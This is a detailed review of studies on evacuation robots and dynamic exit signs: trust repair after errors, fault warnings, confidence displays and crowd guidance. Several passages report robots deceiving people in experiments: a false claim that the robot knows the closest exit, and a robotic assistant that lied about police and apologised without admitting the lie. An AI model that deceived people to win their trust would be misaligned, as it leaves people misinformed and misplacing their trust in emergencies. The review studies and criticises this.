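| Detour | Promise | Right after the error | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Detour | Apology | Right after the error | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Detour | Empty bubble | During the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Detour | Promise | During the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
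| Detour | Apology | During the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| Detour | "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The counts for the six groups with a speech bubble come from working backwards from the paper's group sizes, totals and significance tests.

All three messages, when shown during the emergency, made participants about as likely to follow the robot as they were to follow one that had made no mistake. Robinette and colleagues had predicted that timing would make no difference, because they had found that participants understood and remembered messages shown right after the error. The result also surprised them because only a one-question survey and a short paragraph about the alarm separated the two times when messages were shown.

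The data don't quite support their conclusion that promises and apologies fail right after an error. Both early messages were followed by rates of about 40%, compared with 24% for silence, and a study with groups this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. When the two early groups are combined, the difference narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

The empty bubble did about as well as the early messages, so some of the benefit may come from any sign that the robot is communicating. The late promise and the claim about the closer exit clearly did better than the empty bubble, so their content mattered. The late apology also did better, but that difference could be due to chance.

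Robinette and colleagues suggest that the promise worked better a minute later because it was then about "this time", a choice people were making at that moment, whereas the earlier promise was about a "next time" that might never come. The results for the apology fit this idea, since its wording barely changed and its timing made less difference. But the promise's wording and timing changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which made it more effective.

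The claim that the robot's exit was closer was not really true, because the marked exit was about as far away. Robinette and colleagues note that participants generally accepted the claim without question.

### Was the timing effect real?

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the comparison with new online participants and varied the procedure to find out why timing mattered. Some groups had a shorter survey between the error and the emergency, others had a limit on how long the late message stayed on screen, and two more had no emergency. The group sizes below come from their significance tests.

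| Message and procedure | People counted | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 31 | 23% |
| Early, shorter survey | 39 | 33% |
| Late | 33 | 70% |
| Late, shorter survey | 36 | 58% |
| Late, shown for five seconds | 31 | 68% |
| Late, shown for three seconds | 30 | 53% |
| Early, no emergency | 36 | 42% |
| Late, no emergency | 50 | 50% |

The timing effect replicated, with a gap of 47 percentage points between the early and late messages, but the reasons are less clear. Nayyar and Wagner thought the shorter survey might help the early message, because people would have less time to forget it, and hurt the late one, because the mistake would be fresher in their minds. Both changes went in those directions but could easily be due to chance.

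They also concluded that people have to read and absorb a message for it to work, because the share who followed the robot fell from 70% to 53% when the message disappeared after three seconds. That drop could also be due to chance. Wagner's slides contain the stronger claim that messages shown too briefly don't repair trust, but even the three-second message drew significantly more followers than the early one.

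Without an emergency, the gap between early and late messages shrank to 8 points. Nayyar and Wagner describe these participants as choosing more or less at random, but random choice among the three obvious routes (the robot's, the signed exit and the way they had come in) would have sent about a third of them after the robot, not half. The emergency does seem to influence how much timing matters, but the researchers removed the countdown along with it, so time pressure alone might be responsible.

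Both studies could exaggerate the effect because the researchers excluded participants who failed to identify the robot's message from a list at the end. This removed 131 people from the 2015 study and 234 of the 558 participants from Nayyar and Wagner's.

Excluding inattentive people is normal in online research, but here it may have removed mostly people who did not follow the robot. Those who followed it had its speech bubble in view, while those who headed straight for the exit sign may never have read the message. Removing them would raise the share of followers among the remaining participants even if the message had persuaded nobody. This problem is less likely with an early message, because participants saw it before they had to choose an exit.

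The 2015 groups seem to have started with about 56 people each. In the worst case, if everyone excluded from the late-promise group had ignored the robot, 26 of the 56, or 46%, would have followed it. That is still well above the 24% for a silent robot, so late promises probably do work. But it is barely above the 40% for early promises, which would leave little of the timing effect.

Nayyar and Wagner's figures give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They recruited about 60 people per group. In the emergency, 33 of those who saw the late message passed the check, and 23 of them followed the robot. Without an emergency, 50 passed and 25 followed. The number of followers was almost the same, but far more people read the message and went another way when there was no emergency.

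The five-second message is counterevidence, because it vanished too soon to give followers extra time to read it, and 68% of the people counted still followed. But people who never looked at the robot would have missed that message too, so the problem remains. Reporting which exits the excluded participants chose would settle the matter without a new experiment.

### Other tasks, other answers

Repair messages seem to have less effect outside the virtual office. The University of Michigan School of Information reports on an analysis of repair strategies and describes their overall effect as marginal, with apologies and explanations working best. The literature review in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) is more favourable and includes promises among the most effective strategies. It also cites LeMasurier and colleagues, who found that detailed explanations of a failure restored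 trust better than generic acknowledgements.

The results may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Most of these studies ask people to rate a robot, whereas the virtual office experiment recorded which way participants went. A message could persuade a hesitant person to follow the robot without much improving their opinion of it.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work alongside a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Most people in Holbrook's virtual emergencies followed a robot despite its repeated errors, but Esterwood and Robert's participants could think less of their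 robot without having to find another way out of a building.

The evidence on timing conflicts. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, cites research by de Graaf and Liefooghe in which apologies worked better soon after the error. Both findings could be right if apologies work best just before the next decision. In a task with one decision after another, an apology right after an error also comes just before the next choice. In an evacuation, the tour and the fire are separate events, so an early apology may have lost its effect by the time it is needed.

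Nagy compared compensation, in which the robot makes up for the harm it has done, with apologies, denials, explanations and silence (later published as Nagy et al., 2025). Compensation produced the most trust and the greatest willingness to work with the robot again. But a guide robot can't give back time lost during a fire, and it is hard to see what else it could offer.

Denial seems a poor choice for a robot that has just driven in circles. In their laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot seemed incompetent or dishonest. A visitor who watched the robot enter the wrong room would also know that the denial was false.

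#### Explanations that take time to work

An explanation may help only after people have seen the robot do well again. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help because it had to help someone evacuate first. Half the players were given this reason, while the other half saw only "I'm busy."

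Players rated their trust from 1 to 10. It fell by similar amounts in both groups, from about 8 to 4.3 after the curt refusal and to 4.7 after the explanation. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 in the refusal group and to 7.9, nearly its original level, in the explanation group.

A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives a weaker result. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the first group and 5.8 in the second. Webb and colleagues treat only the first drop as significant, but the two are almost the same size.

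The refusal was also justified, unlike a wrong turn, so players learned from the explanation that the robot had not really failed. They had the rest of a 20-minute game to see it work properly. An evacuee who has to choose an exit seconds after a robot's error would do so when trust was lowest.

#### Sad faces and suspicion

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the material-delivery task and 38% in the information-gathering task.

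Trust recovered mostly on questions about how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That is a reasonable response to an apology, but someone choosing an exit needs the robot to be competent. The study also seems to have had no group whose robot failed and stayed silent, so some of the trust might have returned anyway.

Ayaz and colleagues found that a robot's expressiveness can have drawbacks. They had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper, which in some conversations interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants and stayed still with others. Its errors reduced trust and influence in both groups.

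The expressive robot's errors also raised participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding. Participants with more oxytocin during those errors trusted the robot less and were less likely to follow its suggestions, which Ayaz and colleagues interpret as suspicion. This correlation can't show that the hormone caused the distrust, but it is a reason not to assume that people will forgive a more expressive robot more easily.

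The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Naderi and colleagues used a sad expression specifically to apologise for a failure, while Pepper's gestures were part of its ordinary conversation. A nod that accompanies an illogical suggestion may make the robot seem manipulative, whereas a sad face after a dropped delivery at least fits what happened. Neither study shows how people would respond to an expressive apology in a smoky corridor, where they might not see the robot's face.

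### No test in a staged fire

No published study appears to have tested trust repair with a physical robot in a staged emergency. Robinette and colleagues planned to do so in 2015, as the next step after the virtual office. But in the main study of the staged fire, everyone who met the robot followed it anyway, so an apology could not have increased the number of followers.

*Red or Blue Door* (2024) set out to test how a drone's errors and later repairs affected whether people took its advice. Seventy-five people searched a virtual reality maze with the drone, but so few took its advice that the researchers could not do the planned analysis. A useful repair experiment needs a situation in which some people follow a robot after an error and others don't.

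A staged fire could meet that condition if the other exit were easy to see. The robot would make mistakes while guiding participants, then give them an apology, a promise or no message as they came out into the smoke. The researchers would have to count everyone who came out, including those who couldn't remember the message.

### When the robot is still broken

A message meant to repair trust can persuade people to follow a robot again even if the robot is still faulty. The late promise in the virtual office worked even though people could not tell whether anything about the robot had changed since the detour. They came to no harm because the robot pointed them to a real exit. A robot with a faulty map could display the same promise while pointing to a dead end, and people would have no more reason to doubt it.

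A message is evidence that the robot now works only if a robot that is still broken would be less likely to give it. In the earlier example, one mistake lowered the visitor's belief that the robot was reliable to 0.69, which is odds of 2.25 to 1. After a message, the odds should be

2.25 × (chance that a reliable robot gives the message) / (chance that an unreliable one does).

A visitor should follow the robot instead of taking the known exit only if they believe the probability that it will guide them correctly is at least about 0.86, or odds of 6 to 1. Before the robot makes a promise, the odds are 2.25 to 1, so a robot that will guide them correctly must be at least 6 / 2.25 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to make the promise as one that won't. If designers program every robot to make a promise after a detour, both kinds are equally likely to make it, and the visitor should still take the known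 exit. In the virtual office, a promise raised the share of people who followed the robot from 24% to 79%.

The message "I fixed my camera" could justify much more confidence in a robot, but only if the robot displays it after passing a test that a faulty camera would fail. If it has not passed such a test, the message is no better evidence than a promise, though it is probably more persuasive.

A less honest apology may repair trust better than an honest one. In 2023, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard reported an experiment in which people drove a friend to hospital in a simulated emergency. A robotic assistant falsely warned them of police ahead to make them slow down, and later responded in one of several ways to having misled them. None of the responses fully restored trust, but a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit the lie worked better than apologies that did. Designers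 who chose messages only by how much trust they restored would have picked the one that left people least informed.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites research in which a robot's promise followed by another failure reduced trust more than no response at all. But that loss of trust comes only after the second failure, when a person in a fire may already be at the wrong end of the building.

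## Robots that signal their own malfunction or uncertainty

An unreliable robot could warn people not to depend on it instead of trying to win back their trust. After the staged fire, Georgia Tech reported that its researchers hoped to learn how robots could show how much trust they deserve. The aim is "trust calibration", which *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* defines as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. In an evacuation, good calibration would mean people follow a working guide and stop following a faulty one. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a guide robot can achieve this by warning people during the emergency while still giving directions.

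### Five ways to warn people

The simplest way for a robot to signal a malfunction is with a fault light or a spoken warning. Robinette and colleagues focused on visual signals when they designed their guide robots because people might not hear spoken instructions in a noisy emergency. But lights can be ambiguous. In the staged fire, red LEDs lit up the robot when it was ready to guide people, so a red fault light on a similar robot could attract people instead of warning them away.

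A robot could also display how confident it is, for instance as a percentage. This needs a screen, and in the Georgia Tech tests people could read the robot's tablet only from nearby, even without smoke. The robot could instead state what it doesn't know, such as whether the back exit is clear. That gives people something specific to check, but takes longer to hear or read than a single word. A robot with arms could point people to a fixed exit sign, although smoke might hide the sign or fire might block the exit. The robot could also shut down, but people might not know whether it has failed or is waiting for them.

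| Signal | Closest test in an emergency experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault warning from staff | Staged fire: an experimenter said during the tour that the robot was "broken again" | All five people followed it or stood by it |
| Fault warning from the robot | Immersive VR: the robot reported during the tour that it was lost | 59% followed it |
| Confidence level | None | – |
| Statement of what the robot doesn't know | None | – |
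| Pointing to fixed exit signs | None | – |
| Shutting down | Immersive VR: the robot announced that it was powering down | Everyone fled or hid |

Both fault warnings came before the alarm. When the emergency began, the robots gave directions as if they were working normally, so people may have thought the warning no longer applied. In the virtual office, a promise had more effect when people saw it while choosing an exit, and the same could be true of a warning. The virtual reality experiment also had no group whose robot did not say it was lost, so the admission may have discouraged some people from following it.

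Shutting down has the best result, but it might not work as well in a quiet, smoky corridor as it did near gunfire or flames. In the dark-room test, two people waited beside the robot instead of leaving. Wagner also warns that evacuees may wait for a robot, or some sign of one, before leaving. A robot that shuts down should therefore make clear that people must leave without it.

### A lost robot may not know it is lost

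A robot can warn people only about problems it can detect. It can usually detect a stopped motor or an unplugged camera, but detecting that it is lost is harder. A robot typically works out its position by comparing its sensor readings with a stored map. If two corridors look alike, the readings from one may fit the other almost perfectly, and the software may report the wrong position with high confidence. The robot may also fail to detect that its map is out of date, since it could still locate itself accurately.

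Other AI systems have similar trouble judging their own reliability. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of how people answer questions with a computer's help, notes that neural networks are often wrong when they report high confidence and can be right when they report low confidence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an AI agent's statements of confidence may therefore mislead users. It suggests testing whether people make better judgments when they see the agent's measured reliability instead of its reports about itself.

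Drills could provide a measure of a guide robot's reliability. Wagner thinks evacuation robots will need regular testing, often once a year, like other emergency equipment. A building could post the results. But a good record in clear corridors would be weak evidence of how the robot performs in a fire. Smoke obscures cameras and scatters laser light, so almost any robot in a smoky corridor would have reason to report low confidence. If they all did, the warning wouldn't help people tell a good guide from a bad one.

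Markers in the building could help a robot detect some of the errors it can't detect alone. Wagner suggests that buildings may need visual codes for robots to read. A mismatch between a code and the robot's calculated position would reveal an error, provided the robot could still see the code.

### Explanations that compete with a crowd

If people respond to a robot's messages regardless of what they say, a warning could attract followers instead of turning them away. The best evidence on this comes from *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020). In its on-screen emergency, a crowd headed toward one exit while a robot pointed to another. The robot had first led each participant to a meeting room by way of a figure eight around some cubicles, and 64% of people in a pilot study rated this tour as bad.

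The researchers recruited 240 people and excluded two because of technical problems. Each person saw one of four messages, all beginning "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". The no-message group came from an earlier study in the same virtual office. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the message continued | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all | 7 of 59 (12%) |
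| Nothing further | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

The last message made people almost as likely to follow the robot as to follow the crowd. It was also untrue, because the two exits were equally far away.

The evidence that empty messages attract followers is weaker. Neither of the first two messages, which gave people no useful information, attracted significantly more followers than silence. Even when the two groups are combined, the difference could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.07). The silent robot was also tested in a separate study, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

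Nayyar and colleagues then compared a 14-word message about the closest exit with a 64-word version that also described the emergency and the robot's abilities. The long message attracted no more followers (39%, compared with 42%), and people who saw it took about 7.5 seconds longer to get out. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.004 for the delay, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.05, so the evidence for the delay is weaker than reported. Still, a robot that listed everything it didn't know could easily delay people for longer than is safe.

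All of these messages invited people to follow, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a warning. The differences between messages suggest that people pay some attention to what a robot tells them. To test whether a warning works because of its meaning, researchers would need to compare it with both silence and a message with no useful information.

### Suspecting a fault and following anyway

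People may also follow a machine they suspect is wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), 176 online participants each watched one of four videos of a healthcare robot in a family home. The robot told its user to take medication at 4 pm, but the user remembered the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

In the low-transparency videos, the robot repeated the time. In the high-transparency videos, it showed its records and explained that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad through the family's shared account. The robot also behaved more sociably in half of the videos of each kind.

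Overall, 113 people (64%) chose the robot's time. The share was 69% with low transparency and 59% with high transparency, when the robot showed its records. This difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24-point drop to a 4-point rise, so the study may have been too small to detect a worthwhile effect. Showing the records clearly changed whom people blamed. Half of participants thought the user had probably made a mistake when transparency was low, compared with 22% when it was high.

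| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| The robot, such as a malfunction or wrong settings | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Someone else changed the information | 12 of 35 (34%) |

Wang and colleagues treat the people who blamed the robot and still followed it as evidence of overtrust. But people who suspected a problem were much less likely to follow than people who blamed the user, so suspicion may have had a large effect. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have picked a cause that justified their choice. Taking a medicine an hour early might also seem harmless, which would make it reasonable to follow a robot they doubted.

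The high-transparency robot never warned that it might be faulty, and it gave evidence to support the new time. The study therefore tests whether access to a robot's records makes people more careful, not whether they obey a fault warning.

### Confidence displays in cars and decision aids

Research on other machines offers more direct tests of confidence displays, with mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it displayed high confidence than when it displayed low confidence. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. An evacuee who remembers the way in is better placed, because that knowledge doesn't depend on the robot.

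The same paper reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer AI answers without making them more accurate. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, stated confidence also did not strongly predict whether people switched their decision, and its effect varied substantially with the quality of the explanation. A displayed confidence percentage may therefore have little influence on someone who has just watched the robot perform.

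Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested ways for a driverless car to show its uncertainty to pedestrians. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street at night in front of the car. In some trials, a screen on the front of the car showed that it had detected a pedestrian with 90% or 20% confidence. In others, the car slowed, sped up and slowed again to suggest hesitation.

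Participants found the screen clearer and trusted the car more when it had one. But four mistook the percentage for the battery level, and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. Some thought the uneven braking was a system error. Luo and colleagues stress that uncertainty is not a malfunction, because a machine that reports low confidence may be working as it should. People in a hurry may not make that distinction.

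People may also disagree about how much confidence is enough. One participant would have crossed at 90%, while another felt unsafe even at 95%. In the corridor example, where following the robot is the better choice above 86% confidence, the second person would reject a robot they should follow. The study can't show whether the display made people safer, because the car always stopped, every version signalled uncertainty in some way, and the researchers measured opinions instead of crossing decisions.

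The most encouraging result comes from Lee and Pitts's driving-simulator study, *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, in which 20 people supervised a partly automated car that displayed its confidence. When the display matched the car's actual reliability, participants trusted the car more and made more correct decisions about whether to take over. This supports confidence displays only for machines that can estimate their own reliability, which a lost robot may be unable to do.

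### What a false warning costs

A warning can also stop people from following a robot that is right. In the corridor example, a right route takes 20 seconds, a wrong one takes 300, and the known exit takes 60. If the robot is right nine times out of ten, people who always follow it take 48 seconds on average, which is 12 seconds less than using the known exit.

Now let the robot give a warning in 80% of the cases in which it is wrong and, by mistake, in 10% of the cases in which it is right. If people take the known exit whenever they get a warning and follow the robot otherwise, the average is

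0.81 × 20 + 0.02 × 300 + 0.17 × 60 ≈ 32 seconds.

Here, 0.81 is the chance that the robot is right and gives no warning, 0.02 the chance that it is wrong and gives none, and 0.17 the chance of a warning. Slightly more than half of the warnings are false, but the system saves about 16 seconds on average because a justified warning saves six times as much time as a false one wastes.

The result reverses if the known exit takes 200 seconds to reach. People who obey the warnings then take about 56 seconds on average, compared with 48 for those who ignore them. The same warning can help a visitor near a familiar exit but harm someone far from one. A robot that knew the distances could warn only people with a good alternative, but calculating those distances also depends on an accurate map.

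False warnings may also lead people to ignore a robot's fault light later, as many already ignore fire alarms. Or they could make people wary of the robot even when it gives no warning, much as hedging made people accept fewer AI answers in general. With the known exit 60 seconds away, the whole benefit of the warnings would disappear if about 57% of people stopped following a robot that had given no warning.

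### Proposals for robots that invite less trust

Some researchers want to prevent overtrust before an emergency begins. In 2018, Wagner and Ayanna Howard, who had both worked on the staged fire, published recommendations with the research ethicist Jason Borenstein. They suggested that designers avoid, at least in some cases, features that encourage people to see a robot as human. They also wanted users to have a chance to learn how a robot can fail, and wanted a robot to warn people about situations it may not be able to handle. Finally, they proposed robots that monitor a person's attention and emotional state to predict overtrust.

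These ideas partly conflict with Wagner's later principles for evacuation robots, which call for an authoritative manner and short interactions. A short, firm instruction such as "Robot fault. Use the exit signs" could satisfy both, but nobody seems to have tested one in an evacuation. Monitoring emotions is further off because a robot would have to read faces through smoke.

Holbrook also advises against making robots too humanlike in some settings. According to UC Merced, faces, voices and gestures that strengthen people's social connection with a robot may also increase the risk. Holbrook's virtual reality results support this, since the humanoid robot led more people toward danger than the plainer one did.

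Social behaviour can have this effect without a human appearance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students search for coded cubes outdoors with a robotic dog. Students trusted the dog's abilities much less when it searched badly and ignored them than when it was competent. When it searched just as badly but followed them around and danced at each success, they reported about as much trust as students with a competent dog. The students were in no danger, and the researchers measured trust by questionnaire, but the result suggests that friendly behaviour can make people overlook poor performance.

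Fewer people would probably follow a plainer robot, whether it was right or wrong. Unlike an accurate warning, a plain design doesn't help people tell which it is. It makes the most sense where people don't depend on the robot to find a good exit.

Training could be more selective. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. It describes overtrust after many uneventful uses as the most important case, and single-session experiments can't detect it. In an office, a fire drill could include a planned robot failure in which the robot directs everyone to the exit signs. This would prepare the staff, but not visitors, who know the building least and have the most reason to follow a robot.

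## Trials of changing exit signs and robots that guide crowds

A robot that sends people to ordinary exit signs may not help, because people can miss the signs or the signs can point to an unusable exit. A dynamic exit sign can change during a fire to point toward a safe route or away from a blocked one. It does much the same job as a guide robot but doesn't have to navigate a smoky corridor. Researchers have tested such signs on several hundred people. The results show how many will pass a nearby exit when directed elsewhere by a machine that has no face or arms and that they have never seen make a mistake.

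### From smoke detector to arrow

The most thoroughly tested system comes from GETAWAY, a European research project that ran from 2011 to 2014. Its signs look like ordinary green "running man" signs until the alarm sounds. Galea, Xie and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Improved Active Dynamic Signage System*, describe what happens next:

1. Fire detectors report smoke, heat and toxic gases, while software counts the people visible on security cameras.
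2. A program called the Decision Engine searches a library of simulated fires for the one that best matches the detectors' readings.
3. Evacuation software tries out a list of prepared escape plans against that fire and that number of people.
4. The Decision Engine ranks the plans by projected deaths and injuries, walking distance, time and use of stairs.
5. A human controller picks a plan.
6. Lights run along the arrows on usable routes, and a red cross lights up on the signs for unusable ones.

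The second step is a weak point, because a real fire may not closely resemble any in the library. Newer software is meant to forecast the fire instead. *A Deep Learning-based Approach for Unsafe Area Prediction in Building Fire Evacuation* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict which parts of a floor will become unsafe, so that signs can change in advance. NIST's route-choosing model, Safe Step, learned by trial and error on simulated fires. In a real building, it would use live sensor readings to keep adjusting the route.

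Safe Step compares routes by "fractional effective dose", the toxic gas a person takes in along the way as a share of the dose that would incapacitate them. An example with invented figures shows why this can favour a longer route. Suppose one exit is 20 seconds away and another is 60 seconds away, and the air on both routes currently adds 0.001 to the dose each second. A planner that considers only present conditions expects doses of 0.02 and 0.06, and picks the nearer exit. But if the gas on the nearer route doubles every five seconds, the dose there is

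0.001 × (5 / ln 2) × (2⁴ − 1) ≈ 0.11,

which is nearly twice the dose on the longer route.

*Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one simulated test, Safe Step's route reduced exposure by about 62% compared with a standard shortest-path method. In another, Safe Step found a usable route where the standard method failed. These results are computer-model estimates of the benefit to people who follow the route. The team still has to account for crowding when many people take the same route. NIST describes the work as early research and estimates that such systems could start to appear in five to ten years.

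### Noticing a sign and obeying it

Galea, Xie and Lawrence (2014), in *Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems*, tested the flashing arrow in corridors at the University of Greenwich. Volunteers who didn't know the building went through one at a time after a fire alarm. At a T-junction, a flashing sign straight ahead pointed left. Of 53 people, 41 (77%) said they had seen it, and all 41 turned left. Of the other 12, six turned left and six turned right.

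In an earlier trial at the same junction, only 38% of people noticed an ordinary sign. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 20 to 57 percentage points, so the flashing lights almost certainly helped. People who saw the flashing sign took 1.8 seconds on average to choose a direction, compared with 5.7 for those who missed it. The researchers determined who had seen the sign mainly through interviews, and video from head-mounted cameras often confirmed the answers.

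Farther on, most participants had to choose between a plain door straight ahead and a side door with a flashing sign above it. Of the 24 who noticed the sign, 21 took the side door, compared with five of the 23 who missed it. Obedience to the sign was still high, but no longer complete, when the other door was more inviting.

In an interview with CFPA-E, a European fire-protection confederation, Ed Galea says the problem is often getting people to notice a sign, since those who see it follow it. That fits the T-junction, where the two corridors looked alike and people had no reason to prefer either. It is less clear whether it applies to a sign that directs people past an exit they can see.

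A sign that marks an exit as closed needs a symbol that people understand without training. In *An International Survey and Full-Scale Evacuation Trial*, Galea, Xie and colleagues tested four designs in an online survey that 613 people completed, just over half of them fire-safety professionals. A large red cross over the whole sign did best, and 92% interpreted it correctly. Only 58% understood a cross over the running man alone, which many took to mean that they shouldn't run.

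Even the large cross misled a few people, who thought the sign was out of order or that they should stay in the building. The designers therefore kept most of its lights steady, because a cross that flashed all over might look like a malfunction. Joakim Olander and co-workers later compared dissuasive signs in a smaller questionnaire study and, according to Galea and colleagues, also found that the flashing red cross gave the clearest message to stay away.

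NFPA Journal (2023) describes an Australian trial that combined more visible signs with sounds and dissuasive messages. The article reports that the sign detection rate rose by 77% and evacuation time fell by 40%. Without the starting rate, the 77% increase doesn't show how many people noticed the signs.

### A platform with three closed exits

Obeying a red cross above an open exit is harder than understanding one on a web page. Galea's group tested whether people would obey such signs in 2013 and 2014, on a 38-metre platform at Sant Cugat station in Barcelona. Most of the volunteers had rarely or never used the station. They stood facing the track until an alarm sounded, and no staff helped them. In the first trial, ordinary signs pointed to the nearest exits. In the others, the signs marked three of the four exits as closed and directed everyone to Exit D at one end.

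The table includes only people who were closer to another exit than to Exit D. The counts in the first row come from subtracting the people who were closest to Exit D.

| Signs | Voice message | Went to Exit D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | Leave by the nearest exit | 2 of 81 (2%) |
| Crosses at closed exits, arrow only at Exit D | Leave by the nearest exit | 43 of 100 (43%) |
| Crosses and arrows together at closed exits | Leave by the nearest exit | 53 of 109 (49%) |
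| Crosses and arrows together at closed exits | Leave immediately | 63 of 109 (58%) |
| Same, but everyone starts at the far end | Leave immediately | 42 of 64 (66%) |

The increase from 2% to 43% is too large to be due to chance, so the signs drew many people away from an exit they would otherwise have used. In the last trial, people had to walk past all three closed exits. Everyone who passed the first one went all the way to Exit D.

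The benefit of the later changes is less certain. Galea and colleagues attribute the rise from 49% to 58% to the new voice message, which no longer contradicted the crosses. That is plausible, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.17), even if everyone chose independently. People probably influenced one another, so each trial is closer to a single observation of a crowd than to a hundred separate choices. In the first trial with crosses, one person at the far end chose Exit D and directed several others there. 58% of the people at that end went to Exit D, compared with 10% and 24% of the two groups next to them.

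Of 59 people who used a closed exit in the first trial with crosses, 45 said afterwards that they had seen emergency signs. Galea and colleagues suggest that these people understood the cross but couldn't see the arrow at the distant Exit D, and so had no alternative. But when the researchers put an arrow beside each cross and kept the same voice message, the share going to Exit D rose by only six percentage points. People may also have used the closed exits because they looked safe. There was no real or artificial fire, and people could see an open way out a few steps away.

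These rates are similar to the 59% who followed a robot in the immersive virtual reality experiment, but the experiments are only loosely comparable. The signs gave directions that were correct under the researchers' scenario, while the robot led people toward danger. None of the sign trials began with a sign that had just been wrong, so they can't show whether people forgive a sign's mistakes as readily as a robot's.

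*Exploring the potential effectiveness of dynamic and static emergency exit signage*, by Filippidis, Xie and colleagues, compares the two kinds of sign in computer simulations of complex buildings. The Greenwich and Barcelona results suggest that such simulations should not use a single rate of obedience, because that rate depends heavily on what else people can see.

### Leading people, handing them over and steering crowds

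Robots posted at junctions work much like a chain of signs. In Nayyar and Wagner's 2019 on-screen comparison, far fewer people followed posted robots than followed a single robot that led them all the way out. Wagner adds that, in simulation experiments, leading also reduced evacuation time more than posting robots did. But in the same group's later physical evacuations, people got out faster with several posted robots than with one that led them.

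Both results come from people, so the gap between a computer model and reality can't fully explain the conflict. The main problem on a screen was getting people to follow at all. Nearly everyone followed in the real building, so walking speed probably mattered more there, and people behind a robot can't walk faster than it does.

Wagner sees other trade-offs. Posted robots don't have to climb stairs or keep up with anyone, and if one fails, people may still notice another. But someone between two robots may not be able to see the next one, especially in smoke or in a hotel with short, winding corridors. People may also get confused if the fire spreads and a robot sends them back the way they came.

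He also rates each approach's readiness for practical use on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 to 9. A single robot that moves to a nearby junction scores 5 to 6, and a chain of robots scores 4 to 5. A robot that leads people out, the method that attracted the most followers on screen, scores only 3.

There is less evidence on robots that guide crowds. Wagner cites a 2015 study by Boukas and colleagues in which a physical robot guided volunteers in a simulated evacuation. Only about 12% of evacuees followed it, but evacuation times improved. A robot may not need to persuade most of a crowd if diverting some people relieves congestion at an exit.

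Most other work on crowds uses computer models. Jiang and co-workers modelled robots as moving obstacles near an exit, where they can help a crowd flow through. In 2022, Zheng and co-workers, including Nayyar and Wagner, published a method for steering a crowd with several robots using "navigation velocity fields". A velocity field assigns a direction and speed to every point on the floor, so the method plans how the whole crowd moves instead of giving instructions to each person.

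A year earlier, Wagner had written that researchers had validated systems of coordinated robots only in simulation. Models like these are accurate only if people respond to robots as the equations assume. When tested on screen, however, most people followed a crowd instead of a silent robot.

In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) model a fire spreading across a grid while robots search for victims and guide them out. Robots that adapted by switching between approaching a victim and leading the way rescued more victims than robots that led continuously, but the researchers detected no increase in victims' trust and no reduction in deaths. Because the victims and their trust were simulated, real evacuees might respond differently.

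### When the guidance is wrong

GETAWAY's designers wanted their signs to fail safely. If the lights don't come on, people still see an ordinary exit sign. This doesn't protect people when the lights work but the sign displays a bad evacuation plan.

Marking a safe exit with a cross slows evacuation. In the first trial with crosses on the Barcelona platform, which had slightly more participants, the last person left after 83 seconds, compared with 45 seconds with ordinary signs. Closing an exit unnecessarily in a small station might therefore delay evacuation by about half a minute, whereas an arrow pointing toward the fire could lead to deaths.

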